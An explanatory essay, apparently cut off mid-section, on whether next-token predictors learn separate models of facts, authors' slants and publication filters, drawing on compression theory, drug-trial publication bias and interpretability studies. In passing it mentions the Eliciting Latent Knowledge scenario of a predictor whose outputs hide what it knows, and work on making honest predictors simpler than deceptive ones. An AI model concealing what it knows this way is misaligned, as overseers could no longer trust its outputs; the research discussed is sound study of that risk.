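# Whether predicting biased documents leads a model to separate the world, the authors and the publication filter

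## What a text predictor is trained to do and what lies behind a document

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers usually build one in two stages. They first train the network to give high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing documents, which produces a text predictor. They then adjust it to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

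Those documents disagree with one another. Their authors know different things and want readers to believe different things, and editors, websites and dataset builders decide which texts survive. To predict such a collection well, a network might form separate internal models of the facts, the people who write about them, and the selection between writing and publication. It might instead rely on local habits of wording, or learn whatever is most regular in the text, including mistakes that nearly all the sources share.

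### Prediction loss as code length

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a probability distribution over the next token, given the tokens before it. During training, the network takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then changes the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The penalty for each token is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the network gave it. This is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for 1/8, and zero for a token predicted with certainty. The average penalty over all tokens is the prediction loss, also called cross-entropy.

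*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes how arithmetic coding, the standard method, turns any text predictor into a program for compressing files. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the actual token's slice, divides that slice in the same way for the next token, and repeats this until the text ends. The width of the final slice is the product of all the predicted probabilities of the tokens that occurred, and picking out a slice of width 1/8 takes about 3 binary digits. A receiver with the same model can use the digits to retrace the divisions and recover the text exactly. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) puts the overhead at no more than 2 bits for a whole output, so the summed loss in bits on a document is very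 nearly the size of the compressed file.

No code can average fewer bits than the entropy of its source, which is the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. Training can only reduce the excess above that minimum. The source here is the stream of documents, not the events they describe, so a sentence doesn't take fewer bits to encode just because it is true.

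### The cost of the model itself

The compressed file is useless to anyone who lacks the model, so a fair count includes the model too. Delétang and colleagues show how much this can matter. Llama 2 7B, an openly released model with seven billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 percent of its original size. With the parameters counted at two bytes each, the figure became 1,408.9 percent, because the parameters alone fill fourteen gigabytes. (A gigabyte is a tiny corpus for such a model; over a much larger one the same parameters would weigh far less.)

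The full count is the description length:

L(model) + L(data given model)

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this a two-part code in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. The sender transmits the model, then the data encoded with its help, and chooses the model that makes the total shortest. An extra bit of model is worth adding only if it shortens the encoded data by more than a bit. The argument that a predictor will keep hidden causes apart rests on the premise that describing them separately makes this total shorter.

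Ordinary training directly minimises only one part of the sum, the data term. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this term is the familiar training loss, while the model term depends on a prior over weights that somebody has to choose. Training affects the model term at most through the biases of the architecture and the optimiser. These include weight decay, a mild pull towards small weights that only some developers use.

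There is some reason to think those biases favour simple functions. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) summarises work by Vallé-Pérez and colleagues, who drew the weights of untrained networks at random and found that the resulting functions were disproportionately simple. But Shaw and colleagues also built by hand a compact solution to an algorithmic task and wrote an objective under which it scored well. Standard optimisers starting from random weights still failed to find a solution of that kind, so the existence of a short description does not guarantee that training will reach it.

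Counting parameters is also a crude way to measure a model's description length. Yang and colleagues describe an alternative, the prequential code, in which the sender never transmits any weights. Sender and receiver agree on a training procedure, and the sender encodes each new block of data with the model trained on the blocks before it. Early blocks take more bits because the model has had little training. The regret is the number of extra bits this code uses compared with encoding all the data under the final model, and it serves as L(model). By this measure, a network with billions of weights can still have a short description if it learns quickly. In the image classifiers that Yang and colleagues tested, the regret tracked the gap between training and test error with correlations above 0.9, but this figure may not carry over to language.

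### The world, the author and the filter

A hidden cause is a variable that shapes a text without being written in it. Three matter for almost any document. The world W is the set of facts the document is about. The author A is whoever wrote it, with particular beliefs, aims and slant. The publication filter S is whatever determines which written or possible documents reach the training data.

In a drug trial, W includes how well the drug works and what happened to the patients. A is the sponsor's staff, who write the report and choose which analysis to put first. S covers the sponsor's decision about whether to submit the report, the journal's preference for positive results, and, for a language model, the crawlers and cleaning scripts that assemble the corpus.

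Usually only published results are visible. Antidepressant trials are an exception because companies had to register them with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when seeking approval, so the agency holds results that no journal published. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* draws on a review by Turner and colleagues that matched 74 registered trials of 12 drugs to the published literature and found that the results of 23 had never been published. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* adds that the FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and that all but one of those were published. The publication filter therefore kept 22 of the other 36 trials out of the literature.

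Authors also influenced the published results, since some articles reported analyses selectively and gave effect sizes that differed from the FDA's. Across the 12 drugs, the effect was between 10 and 41 percent smaller in the FDA data than in the published articles. The two drugs with the smallest differences, fluoxetine and paroxetine CR, had no unpublished trials, so missing trials cannot explain their differences of 10 and 11 percent, which presumably come from selective reporting.

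Without a registry, the causes are much harder to tell apart. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* finds that, among industry-sponsored trials, 92 percent of those funded by industry alone favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding. The gap could come from slant in the papers, but it could also come from the world, since companies may be the sole funders of the trials most likely to succeed, or from a publication filter, since they may leave more of their failures unpublished. The sample is also filtered by citation, because it includes only highly cited papers.

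For a given world and a given filter, the probability that a document d turns up in the corpus is proportional to

Σ_A P(A) × P(d | W, A) × P(kept | d, S)

The formula multiplies how common each kind of author is by how likely such an author is to write d given the facts and by the chance that d gets published, then sums over kinds of author. One factor can rise while another falls, leaving the product unchanged. For example, a strong drug with an even-handed journal and a weak drug with a selective one can yield the same set of published articles. A hidden cause is identifiable when the data and stated assumptions together determine it uniquely, which the formula does not guarantee.

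Prediction loss depends only on the combined effect of the world, the authors and the publication filter. The FDA judged 37 of the 51 published antidepressant trials positive, or 73 percent, compared with 51 percent of all trials in the registry. A model predicting the outcomes of published trials does best by giving a positive outcome a probability of 73 percent, for a loss of about 0.85 bits per trial. Using the registry's figure would raise the loss to about 0.98 bits. So far, the loss gives the model a reason to match the proportion of positive results among published trials, but no obvious reason to learn what produced it.

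### What the weights can store and what the context has to supply

A network gets information about the three causes in different ways. Facts recur across documents, so many documents whose authors have little else in common mention that fluoxetine is an antidepressant, and each mention pushes the weights in the same direction. The weights can therefore come to store the fact, which can then help the network predict a document that never mentions it. Repetition seems to matter a good deal. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) cites earlier findings that the number of documents bearing on a fact predicts how accurately models report it.

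Different documents have different authors, often unlabeled. A model's weights can hold general knowledge about kinds of author, but the evidence about which kind wrote the current document has to come from the context. Andreas demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type believes a set of propositions, another believes a different set, and the third believes everything in both. Each article is a string of ten propositions by a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformers behind current language models, on 10,000 of these articles. By the fifth token, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98 percent accuracy.

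That is close to the best possible result. Suppose the two belief sets are equally large and do not overlap, and that each token is one proposition. Five propositions from a single set then make a one-sided author 32 times as likely as an author who believes both sets but happened to draw from only one. An ideal reader would be wrong only in the second case, which accounts for about 2 percent of all articles.

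Neither route conveys the filter to the network directly. A document that passed the filter contains no trace of those that didn't, so the filter shows only in the proportions of the documents that exist. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that a model trained mainly on positive results learns a picture of science in which most experiments succeed. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure the distortion. A network can also learn about the filter from documents that describe it. For example, it can learn from a review of unpublished trials that journals favour positive results, just as it learns any other fact about the world.

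### Factored and joint representations

As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Any representation of W, A or S during a prediction would have to be in these activations, and it could take two forms. A factored representation keeps each hidden cause in its own part of the activations, so that one can change without the others. A joint representation has a separate place for every combination of causes.

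*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of dimensions each kind of representation needs. If the causes have d₁, d₂, …, dₙ possible states, a joint representation of a reader's uncertainty needs d₁d₂…dₙ − 1 dimensions, while a factored one needs only (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (dₙ − 1). If the drug has three possible strengths, the sponsor three degrees of slant and the journal three degrees of strictness, the joint form takes 26 dimensions and the factored form takes 6. For the five three-state factors in the paper's experiments, the figures are 242 and 10. The paper also defines the parts of a factored representation as orthogonal, meaning that they lie along directions at right angles, so moving within one part doesn't change the others.

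Shai and colleagues prove that factoring loses no information when the causes are conditionally independent, meaning that a reader who has seen the next token can update the estimate of each cause separately. Biased documents tend to violate this condition, and factoring then loses information. Suppose a drug either works or does not, a sponsor is either slanted or honest, all four combinations are equally likely, and a glowing report appears exactly when the drug works or the sponsor is slanted. After reading such a report, a careful reader assigns probability 1/3 to each of the three remaining combinations. A factored code stores only that the drug works with probability 2/3 and that the sponsor is slanted with probability 2/3. Multiplying the two estimates gives probability 1/9 to a useless drug with an honest sponsor, a combination the report rules out. A network that factors W from A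 would make errors of this sort unless it used extra dimensions to correct them.

### Dependence, presence and separation

Researchers look for such codes with two main tools, probes and interventions. A probe, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it, is a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Probes are usually linear, meaning they do little more than take a weighted sum of the activations. In an intervention, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) takes from Ravfogel and colleagues the standard that a good intervention should alter the one intended factor and leave the rest as intact as possible, and that researchers should state beforehand which way the behaviour should move.

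In *Beliefs in feedback*, for example, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by two interacting automata. They then overwrote the part of the activations that encoded one automaton's state with values from a different history. The predictions moved about 98 percent of the way to those of an ideal observer with the altered belief. Not every process they tried could be steered this way.

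Discussions of the subject often conflate three claims. Dependence means that the model's predictions change when the cause changes. Presence means that the activations contain the cause in a form that a probe can read. Separation means that the model represents the cause separately from the others, as a factored representation does. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts the meanings of "representation" by whether a state carries information, whether its format is usable, and whether the system uses it. Separation is not one of these criteria, and a code could meet all three without representing drug and sponsor separately.

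A probe can read a quantity from a network's activations even when the network's output doesn't depend on those activations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that a probe could read the count from final-layer activations, although swapping them had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, swapping some activations changed the answer, even though a probe could read little from them. A network may also encode several causes and use them all without representing them separately. For example, a network with one slot for each of the 27 combinations of drug, sponsor and journal would respond correctly to all three causes, and a linear probe could recover each of them by adding up the right slots. Testing whether the network holds them separately requires an intervention that changes the estimate of the drug and leaves the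 sponsor and the journal unchanged.

Even testing whether the network represents the filter is difficult. If every document in a corpus passed the same journal's rule, the network can account for the filter by giving the word "significant" a somewhat higher probability. Its predictions then depend on the filter, since a different filter would have produced a different model, but a probe can't be trained to detect a variable that has only one value. A proper test needs a corpus with more than one filter, such as registry entries alongside journal articles, and some clue in the text about which filter each document passed.

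## The case that the shortest description keeps world, authors and filter apart

A predictor can match the share of positive results among published trials with a single number, but a real corpus holds far more to predict, because the same drugs, sponsors and journals appear in thousands of documents in different combinations. A description that treats every combination separately has to repeat each fact about a drug for every sponsor who writes about it, and each sponsor's habits for every drug. A description is shorter if it states each fact, each author's slant and each filter's rule once and then combines them. If training favours short descriptions, it should favour models that represent the world, the authors and the filter separately.

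### Data collection as a camera

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest version of the argument as it applies to language models. It uses a thought experiment from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Christiano and colleagues, in which engineers train a model to predict footage from a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen in front of the lens so that the footage looks unchanged. The predicted footage therefore doesn't reveal whether the diamond is still there, even if the model contains that information.

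Hubinger and colleagues treat the collection of training data as a camera, by which they mean any operation that maps the world to data. For a language model, this operation maps events to what people put on the internet, then to what developers scrape and keep, and finally to the tokens in the training corpus.

They argue that a good predictor "needs to model both the world and the camera". It has to model the camera because every observation comes through it. A model that got every event right but didn't account for which events reach the footage would still predict the wrong images. It also has to model the world beyond the camera's view, because anything there may affect the view later. In the drug example, a safety finding that goes unpublished this year may change what next year's articles report.

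In this account the authors are part of the world, and the camera corresponds roughly to the publication filter. Hubinger and colleagues think it implausible that a capable model would represent only the author of the current text, even though that would be simpler, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. A sponsor's report, for instance, depends on what happened to the patients as well as on the sponsor's habits. They expect a model to represent a writer's immediate surroundings closely and distant matters coarsely, because extra detail about the world brings diminishing returns in prediction.

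The same work also compares how complicated the parts are. Hubinger and colleagues place "the vast majority of the complexity" of next-token prediction in the model of the world. The camera should cost little on top of that, since the way somebody collected the data is one more fact about the world. They see one complication. A model also needs some rule for cases the training data never settled, such as what the camera would show if no humans were around to curate the data, and picking one rule out of many takes extra bits. They suggest that developers collect data by as simple a procedure as possible, which would make the right camera cheaper to specify. (Their purpose is to make honest predictors simpler relative to deceptive ones, but the saving in bits is the same.)

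They mention the filter only briefly. A model could lower its loss by modelling how developers curate the data, so developers who remove inconvenient material from it risk teaching the model to predict their filtering.

All this concerns what a good predictor has to take into account, not how it arranges that information internally. Hubinger and colleagues describe the predictor as a kind of Bayes net, a network of linked variables that lets one reason back from observations to causes. When a reader objected in the online discussion of their work that this was a very strong claim, the reply was that the Bayes net and the backward reasoning were only "conceptual handles", and that the model probably implements neither. The camera account therefore gives a reason to expect a model's predictions to depend on the world and the filter. The argument that the model represents them separately has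 to rely on description length.

### Latent identities behind the articles

James Bowery reached a similar view from data compression. The Hutter Prize is a contest to compress a gigabyte of English Wikipedia, and the decompression program counts towards the size of an entry. Bowery says he suggested Wikipedia as the corpus. He wanted a contest that would reward attributing text to its sources, and had first hoped to use Wikipedia's edit log, but it was too big. He claims that the best possible compression of Wikipedia would have to discover latent identities, the hidden people or groups behind the articles. It would sort these identities into kinds and use them, along with the topic, to predict each article's slant and idiom.

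A mailing-list post by Bowery (2022), *The Science of Algorithmic Bias vs the Industry of "Algorithmic Bias" To Impose Bias*, gives an example in which 4,096 reports put the boiling point of water at 99°C and 512 put it at 100°C. A short description treats one value as true and corrects the other group by one degree. The correction takes the same number of bits in either direction, but the description also has to state how many times it applies, which takes 12 bits for 4,096 reports and 9 bits for 512. Treating the 100°C reports as biased therefore makes the description 3 bits shorter.

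So on these reports alone, the shortest description gives the wrong boiling point for water at standard pressure. Bowery answers that if the corpus also contains many sea-level readings of other quantities, treating 100°C as the true value may shorten the description of those readings by more than the 3 bits it adds here. He expects true values to be identified mainly through such cross-checks between fields.

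*The Foundation World Model That Might Have Been*, a similar forum post, shows how a hidden author could enter the description. In its example, one company makes all the thermometers, and they all read 101°C in boiling water at sea level but are otherwise correct. Comparing the thermometers with each other would never expose the fault, but other kinds of instrument would. The shortest description of all the measurements would then include the company as a hidden cause with a one-degree bias for boiling water. The post conjectures that more diverse instruments allow a more accurate measurement of bias, and reports finding no earlier work on the question.

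Bowery makes this claim only about the shortest description, not about actual language models. In the same 2022 post he calls those models the antithesis of the Hutter Prize, because their makers boast about how large the models are. The essay *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* questions the use of Wikipedia as the test, arguing that predicting a fixed copy mostly rewards learning local regularities in the text, and that predicting future edits would require more knowledge of the world.

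Academic statements of the idea are more cautious. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) says that "in order to compress a dataset, one must understand its structure". It gives the example of a three-word sentence that begins "John spoke". The last word is almost certainly an adverb, so a compressor with a grammar can save bits on it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) extends the principle to the writer, suggesting that the most efficient compression of human texts "may involve encoding values of the hidden variables that generated them", including the author's beliefs and intentions.

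Andreas gives an example of why encoding beliefs would help a predictor. Suppose a document claims that rutabagas are sentient and is about to give the best evidence. The claim is false and presumably rare in the training data, so memorised text won't help much. To continue the document plausibly, the predictor needs some idea of what else a person who believed this would believe.

But Andreas doesn't think the same reasoning gives the model beliefs of its own. If a model is trained on a corpus written by people who contradict each other, he sees no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition. In his view, it encodes only the beliefs of whichever author it is modelling at the time. His toy encyclopedia contains no facts beyond what its authors believe, so a separate table of the truth would not shorten its description. Hubinger and colleagues disagree with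 him about what to expect, and the disagreement depends on how much a corpus's authors have in common.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) accepts that compression always reflects sensitivity to some structure, but points out that the structure may be in the notation. A stenographer's shorthand, for example, works on any text in that notation but doesn't help predict the position of Venus. So even if compression requires understanding, that doesn't tell us what a compressor will understand. Whether a shared model of the world and a model of each author are worth having depends on how many bits they save.

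### Fifty authors and a thousand facts

Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no facts, divided into 20 topics of 50, and the right answer is "yes" for about half of them. Fifty authors each report every fact. Each author always reports "yes" on two pet topics and reports accurately on the other 18. The pair of pet topics differs from author to author. The corpus contains 50,000 reports, and there are three natural ways to describe it.

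| Description | What it contains | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tables | Every author's 1,000 answers | 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 |
| Shared facts with exceptions | The 1,000 facts once, and a list of each author's errors | 1,000 + 50 × 282 ≈ 15,100 |
| Shared facts with slants | The 1,000 facts once, and each author's two topics | 1,000 + 50 × 7.6 ≈ 1,380 |

Separate tables take one bit per report, with no use of the fact that the authors are writing about the same world.

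The description with exceptions states the facts once and then lists where each author departs from them. An author's two pet topics contain 100 facts. "Yes" is correct for about half of these, so the author makes about 50 errors. Specifying which 50 of the 1,000 facts the author gets wrong takes about 282 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose them. Most of the reports now need no further bits, but the list allows for errors on any of the 1,000 facts, even though they all fall within two topics.

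The description with slants replaces the list of errors with the rule that produces them. There are 190 ways to choose 2 topics from 20, so identifying an author's pair takes log₂ 190, or about 7.6 bits. Those bits and the fact table are enough to reconstruct all 1,000 of the author's answers, including the errors.

Replacing separate tables with a shared fact table saves about 34,900 bits, or 72 percent of the total saving. Replacing exceptions with slants saves the other 13,700 bits. By this measure, modeling the world saves far more than modeling the authors, so a predictor with limited capacity should learn the world first.

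How much of the saving comes from the facts and how much from the authors depends on which is modelled first, though. Suppose a description models the slants but has no shared fact table. For each author, it needs 7.6 bits to specify the two slanted topics and then has to write out the other 900 answers in full, for a total of about 45,400 bits across all authors. Modelling the authors now saves only 4,600 bits, a third of what it saves when the description already includes the facts. An author's slant is a departure from the facts, so most of the saving from describing it depends on having the facts to compare it with. Learning the two together therefore saves more bits than the sum of what each would save alone.

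The shared table also ends up with the true answers. On average, only 5 of the 50 authors have a given topic as a pet topic, and the other 45 report it accurately. If the table had the wrong answer for one fact, the description would need an exception for each accurate author. Each exception takes about 10 bits, because it has to name one fact out of 1,000. A single wrong entry would therefore add about 450 bits, compared with the 3 bits that decided the boiling point of water. This result depends on the accurate authors agreeing with each other, and the calculation makes no reference to which answers are true.

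The example's count leaves out the program that combines facts and slants, whose length doesn't grow with the number of authors. It also assumes that each fact's topic is obvious. Stating how 1,000 facts divide into 20 topics would add about 4,200 bits. The total would then be about 5,600 bits, still little more than a third of what listing exceptions takes.

Real authors may also take fewer bits to describe than these, because they come in groups. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) assumes that each author, or agent, has certain beliefs and a style, and that similar agents share a persona. If the 50 authors fell into 5 camps, with everyone in a camp sharing the same two pet topics, stating the 5 pairs of topics would take 38 bits and assigning each author to a camp about 116, so the slants would take 154 bits instead of 379. A predictor could then recognise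 an unfamiliar author's camp from a few reports and immediately apply the rest of that camp's slant.

### Predicting a known author on a new fact

The separation also helps with text outside the corpus. Suppose all 50 authors report a new fact in one of the 20 topics. Separate tables contain nothing about a new fact, so the reports take 50 bits. A model with a shared table that doesn't represent slants needs about 15 bits: 1 to learn the fact, and the rest to allow for a 5 percent chance of error by each author. A model that has learned the slants can predict a "yes" from the authors who have this as a pet topic before anyone has checked the fact. The first report by an accurate author takes 1 bit, and the model can then predict all the others.

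The benefit is similar when a new author reports on familiar facts. Describing the newcomer takes 1,000 bits with a separate table, about 282 with a list of exceptions and 7.6 with a slant. The model would have to work out the slant from the newcomer's reports, but one false "yes" is enough for it to identify a pet topic and predict the rest of the reports on that topic.

Factoring does more than save storage. A joint representation has no basis for predicting a combination of author and fact that is missing from its training data. A factored one can use what was learned about the author elsewhere and about the fact from other people. It is also easier to update. If one fact changes, the factored representation needs one new entry, while separate tables need a correction for every accurate author.

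However, a slant learned on 20 topics doesn't determine what the author will do on a 21st, unless the pet topics follow some further rule, such as favouring whatever a sponsor sells. Hubinger and colleagues raise the same problem for the camera, since many rules can agree on the training data but differ outside it.

### What the corpus has to be like

Three properties of the example corpus produce these savings, and a real one may lack any of them.

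The argument requires the authors to report on some of the same facts. If each of the 50 authors reported 20 facts that nobody else reported, the corpus would contain 1,000 reports, and a shared table would need just as many bits as separate ones. A single author who covered everything would not help either, because the shortest description includes a fact about the world only if somebody's report depends on it. That description would give the author's two pet topics and the other 900 answers, in about 908 bits, and would leave out the truth about the pet topics. Stating those 100 facts would add 100 bits without improving any prediction, because the author answers "yes" on those topics whatever the truth is.

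Modelling an author's slant shortens the description only if the slant follows a rule. If each author's 50 errors were scattered at random among the facts, listing them would take at least the 282 bits, and modelling the author beyond an overall error rate would save nothing. The rule needn't be strict. Suppose authors falsely answer "yes" on 45 of the roughly 50 false items in their pet topics and answer the other 5 correctly. Listing those 5 takes about 21 bits per author, which brings the whole description to about 2,400 bits. Some rules are too weak or too rarely useful to save more bits than they take to state, but this one is well worth including. The direction of error in the antidepressant literature was regular, since the published effects were too large for every drug.

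Finally, the errors have to differ between sources. If all 50 authors had the same two pet topics, no report would contradict another, and the shortest description would have "yes" for those 100 facts in the shared table. This is why the forum post on thermometers brings in other kinds of instrument.

Even so, more varied sources don't always provide better evidence. The claim that they do, other things being equal, is known in philosophy as the variety-of-evidence thesis. Claveau and Grenier use probability models in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* to show that it fails in more circumstances than earlier work had found, and that it can fail whatever the probability that the sources are unreliable. So the argument needs a narrower assumption than the general value of diversity. It must assume that, for any given fact, enough of the people who report it make their errors about other facts.

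### Whether the learner looks for short descriptions

The remaining premise is about training itself, and it is the one the sources dispute most directly. The ideal learner for this argument is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. The weight it assigns to a text x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

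Each additional bit in a program halves its weight. The method predicts what comes next by comparing the weights of the possible continuations. A theorem bounds its total squared error by an amount that grows with the length of the shortest program for the source. The method would do well on the 50 authors, because a short program generates everything they write. No computer can run the method exactly, so the question is whether ordinary training approximates it.

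Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to prove that minimising a language model's prediction loss amounts to a search for short programs. They build a program that reproduces a given text from four parts: the language model, the text as compressed by that model, a count of decoding steps and a random seed. Lower loss shortens the compressed text and therefore the whole program, which gives the program more weight under Solomonoff's formula.

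Because the weights stay fixed after training, Wan and Mei treat them as part of the machine that runs the programs, so the weights add nothing to a program's length. This is the weak point, because it leaves out the term that matters most for the present argument. Without counting the weights, a network that had memorised 50 separate tables would score the same as a network with one fact table and 50 slants, since both could compress the 50,000 reports to almost nothing.

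Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject the conclusion. They argue that prediction loss rewards fitting the probabilities in the data and does not weight programs by length. They also report testing how well 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, predict the next digit in sequences produced by small programs. They compared each model with a simple counter, which predicts from how often each digit has appeared so far. A mixture of predictors that gives this counter a weight of one tenth can never do more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits worse than the counter. Every model exceeded that limit, and after 24 digits the best was 4.5 bits worse than the counter and the median was 36.5 bits worse.

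That is good evidence against the claim that these models perform Solomonoff induction on any sequence they are given. It is less relevant to the argument that they separate the world, the authors and the filter, because the test measures how models handle unusual digit sequences in a prompt, while that argument concerns what they learn from a very large corpus of documents during training. Zenil and colleagues also allow that networks may learn internal algorithms or structured representations.

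One could try to repair the premise by counting the size of the weights as part of the description, as the Hutter Prize does, but this gives odd results at the scale of modern models. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that a model a terabyte larger than its rival, and better by 0.01 bits per byte of text, would need about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size. Shaw and colleagues prove that there are objectives for transformers that, when minimised, would compress any dataset optimally, up to a constant, as the resources grow, but ordinary training uses none of them. The 50 separate tables would also fill only about 6 kilobytes, so lack of space would not force a model with billions of parameters to find the shorter description.

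A better defence uses the prequential code, which counts only a learner's errors on new data. Suppose the 50,000 reports arrive in random order and each appears only once. A learner that keeps a separate fact table for each author can't use those tables to predict later reports, because no author reports the same fact twice, so its loss stays at about 1 bit per report until the end. An ideal learner that starts with all possible fact tables and slants, and rules them out as the reports come in, has a total loss of at most 1,380 bits. So as long as the data keep being new, the ordinary training loss penalises a model for failing to share facts between authors, even though the loss has no term for the model's size.

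This shows that a model which combines facts and slants correctly would get a lower loss. But gradient descent might not find such a model, just as Shaw and colleagues' optimisers failed to reach the hand-built solution. A network could also get the lower loss without keeping facts and slants apart in its activations.

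## The case that shallow heuristics are enough

Gradient descent may stop well short of a model that combines facts and slants, and on one rival view it usually does. A shallow heuristic is a local rule that predicts well on common text without representing what produced it, such as "after *statistically*, expect *significant*". Someone who holds this view can agree that a full account of the world, the authors and the filter would predict better. They think simple rules achieve most of the possible improvement in prediction, and that the remaining improvement is too small or too scattered for training to produce the full account.

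### What the loss pays for

Prediction loss is averaged over all the tokens in the training text, so a useful rule reduces it each time the rule applies. Most words in an article about a drug trial depend on grammar, stock phrases and journal conventions, and only a few depend on whether the drug worked. Suppose that in a 1,000-word article, knowing the result saves one bit on each of five words, for a total of 5 bits. A slightly better grasp of medical phrasing that saves a tenth of a bit on every word would save 100 bits.

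Hubinger and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own proposal. To reach low loss, a model must get "a lot of random fiddly details" right, such as synonyms and formatting, which leaves less capacity for anything else. They expect the problem to fade because such details are easier to predict than large-scale events, so once a model has learned them, further improvement must come from predicting other things.

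A model's capacity and computation are both limited. A network has a fixed number of weights, and a standard transformer does roughly the same amount of work for an easy token as for a hard one. A model needs a chain of inferences to work out from scattered clues what happened to the patients, what the sponsor wanted and what the editor cut. It needs very little computation to recall which word usually comes next. Hubinger and colleagues accept part of this in their camera argument, which allows for diminishing returns from modelling more of the world. They don't say when those returns become too low for a model of something to be worth having at all, so someone who thinks this happens early could accept everything they write on the subject.

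The order of learning also favors shallow heuristics. Gradient descent moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss now, so a model tends to learn first the patterns that improve prediction without relying on anything learned earlier. Word frequencies help immediately, while knowing an author's slant, as in the 50-author example, helps much less until the model has learned the facts.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, followed this order in 1,418 training snapshots of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They recorded the probability each snapshot gave to words in sentences that were not in the training data, and tried to predict those probabilities from simple statistics. Early in training, the models' predictions mostly tracked how common each word was. Later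 they tracked how often the word followed the one before it, then the two before it, and so on up to four.

Word frequency, the frequency of five-word sequences, and how close a word's meaning was to its context together explained between 86 and 98 percent of the variation at their peak. That share then fell but stayed above half for the rest of training, even in the largest models.

This is good evidence about what models learn first, but weaker evidence that they need nothing else. Even a predictor with a perfect model of every drug and sponsor would agree with word statistics much of the time, because it too would predict common phrases. The fit also fell most in the largest models, when they were beginning to outscore smaller ones on benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues take this as a sign that those models had started to use more complex cues.

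### Form without meaning

The best-known statement of the position is older and goes further. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue that a language is a system of pairs of form and meaning, and that training text supplies only the form. They call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, on their account, it stitches together sequences of forms according to how they have combined in the past, without "any model of the world". They cite studies in which researchers removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding and found that models had been relying on those cues.

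They also offer an explanation for why a model can seem to represent an author. Readers interpret text, including generated text, by building a partial picture of whoever wrote it, so the coherent author they sense behind the output would come from the readers themselves.

The argument from form is less decisive than it looks. In the 50-author example, a learner sees only "yes" and "no" beside the names of authors and questions, yet the shortest description of those marks contains all 1,000 facts. The learner cannot connect the facts to what they describe, and if meaning requires that connection, Bender and colleagues are right that the learner lacks meaning. But it can still hold a table that matches the world and use it to predict. The studies of accidental cues also apply more narrowly than they seem to, because they covered BERT and similar models on particular tests.

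The way developers clean web text is a good case for a shallow treatment of the filter. To build the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which was used to train a trillion-parameter model, developers discarded every page that contained any of about 400 listed words, most of them related to sex. A model trained only on the remaining pages can match that filter by giving those words almost no probability, without representing the list or the discarded pages.

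### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Addition is a useful test case because its shortest description is well understood. Column addition with carrying takes a few lines of code and covers every sum. If training favours short descriptions, we might expect a network that adds well to have learned something like it.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, do arithmetic. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activations at a time with those from a different calculation, to see which components the answer depended on. In Llama3-8B, their main example, the components they identified accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance on these prompts. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough.

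Most of those neurons follow narrow rules. One responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division, or when the two numbers are the same. No single rule produces 158, but many of them each raise its probability slightly, and together they make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 percent of the important neurons into types like these, and they call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

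They then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule. Accuracy on the prompts to which that rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other prompts. When the model answered wrongly, it was because the applicable neurons pushed the correct answer too weakly, not because there were too few of them. The prompts it got wrong had slightly more applicable neurons than the ones it got right. The developers of Pythia-6.9B released snapshots from throughout its training. The model already relied on the same kind of mechanism at the earliest snapshot with good arithmetic, about a sixth of the way through, so the rules did not replace an earlier method.

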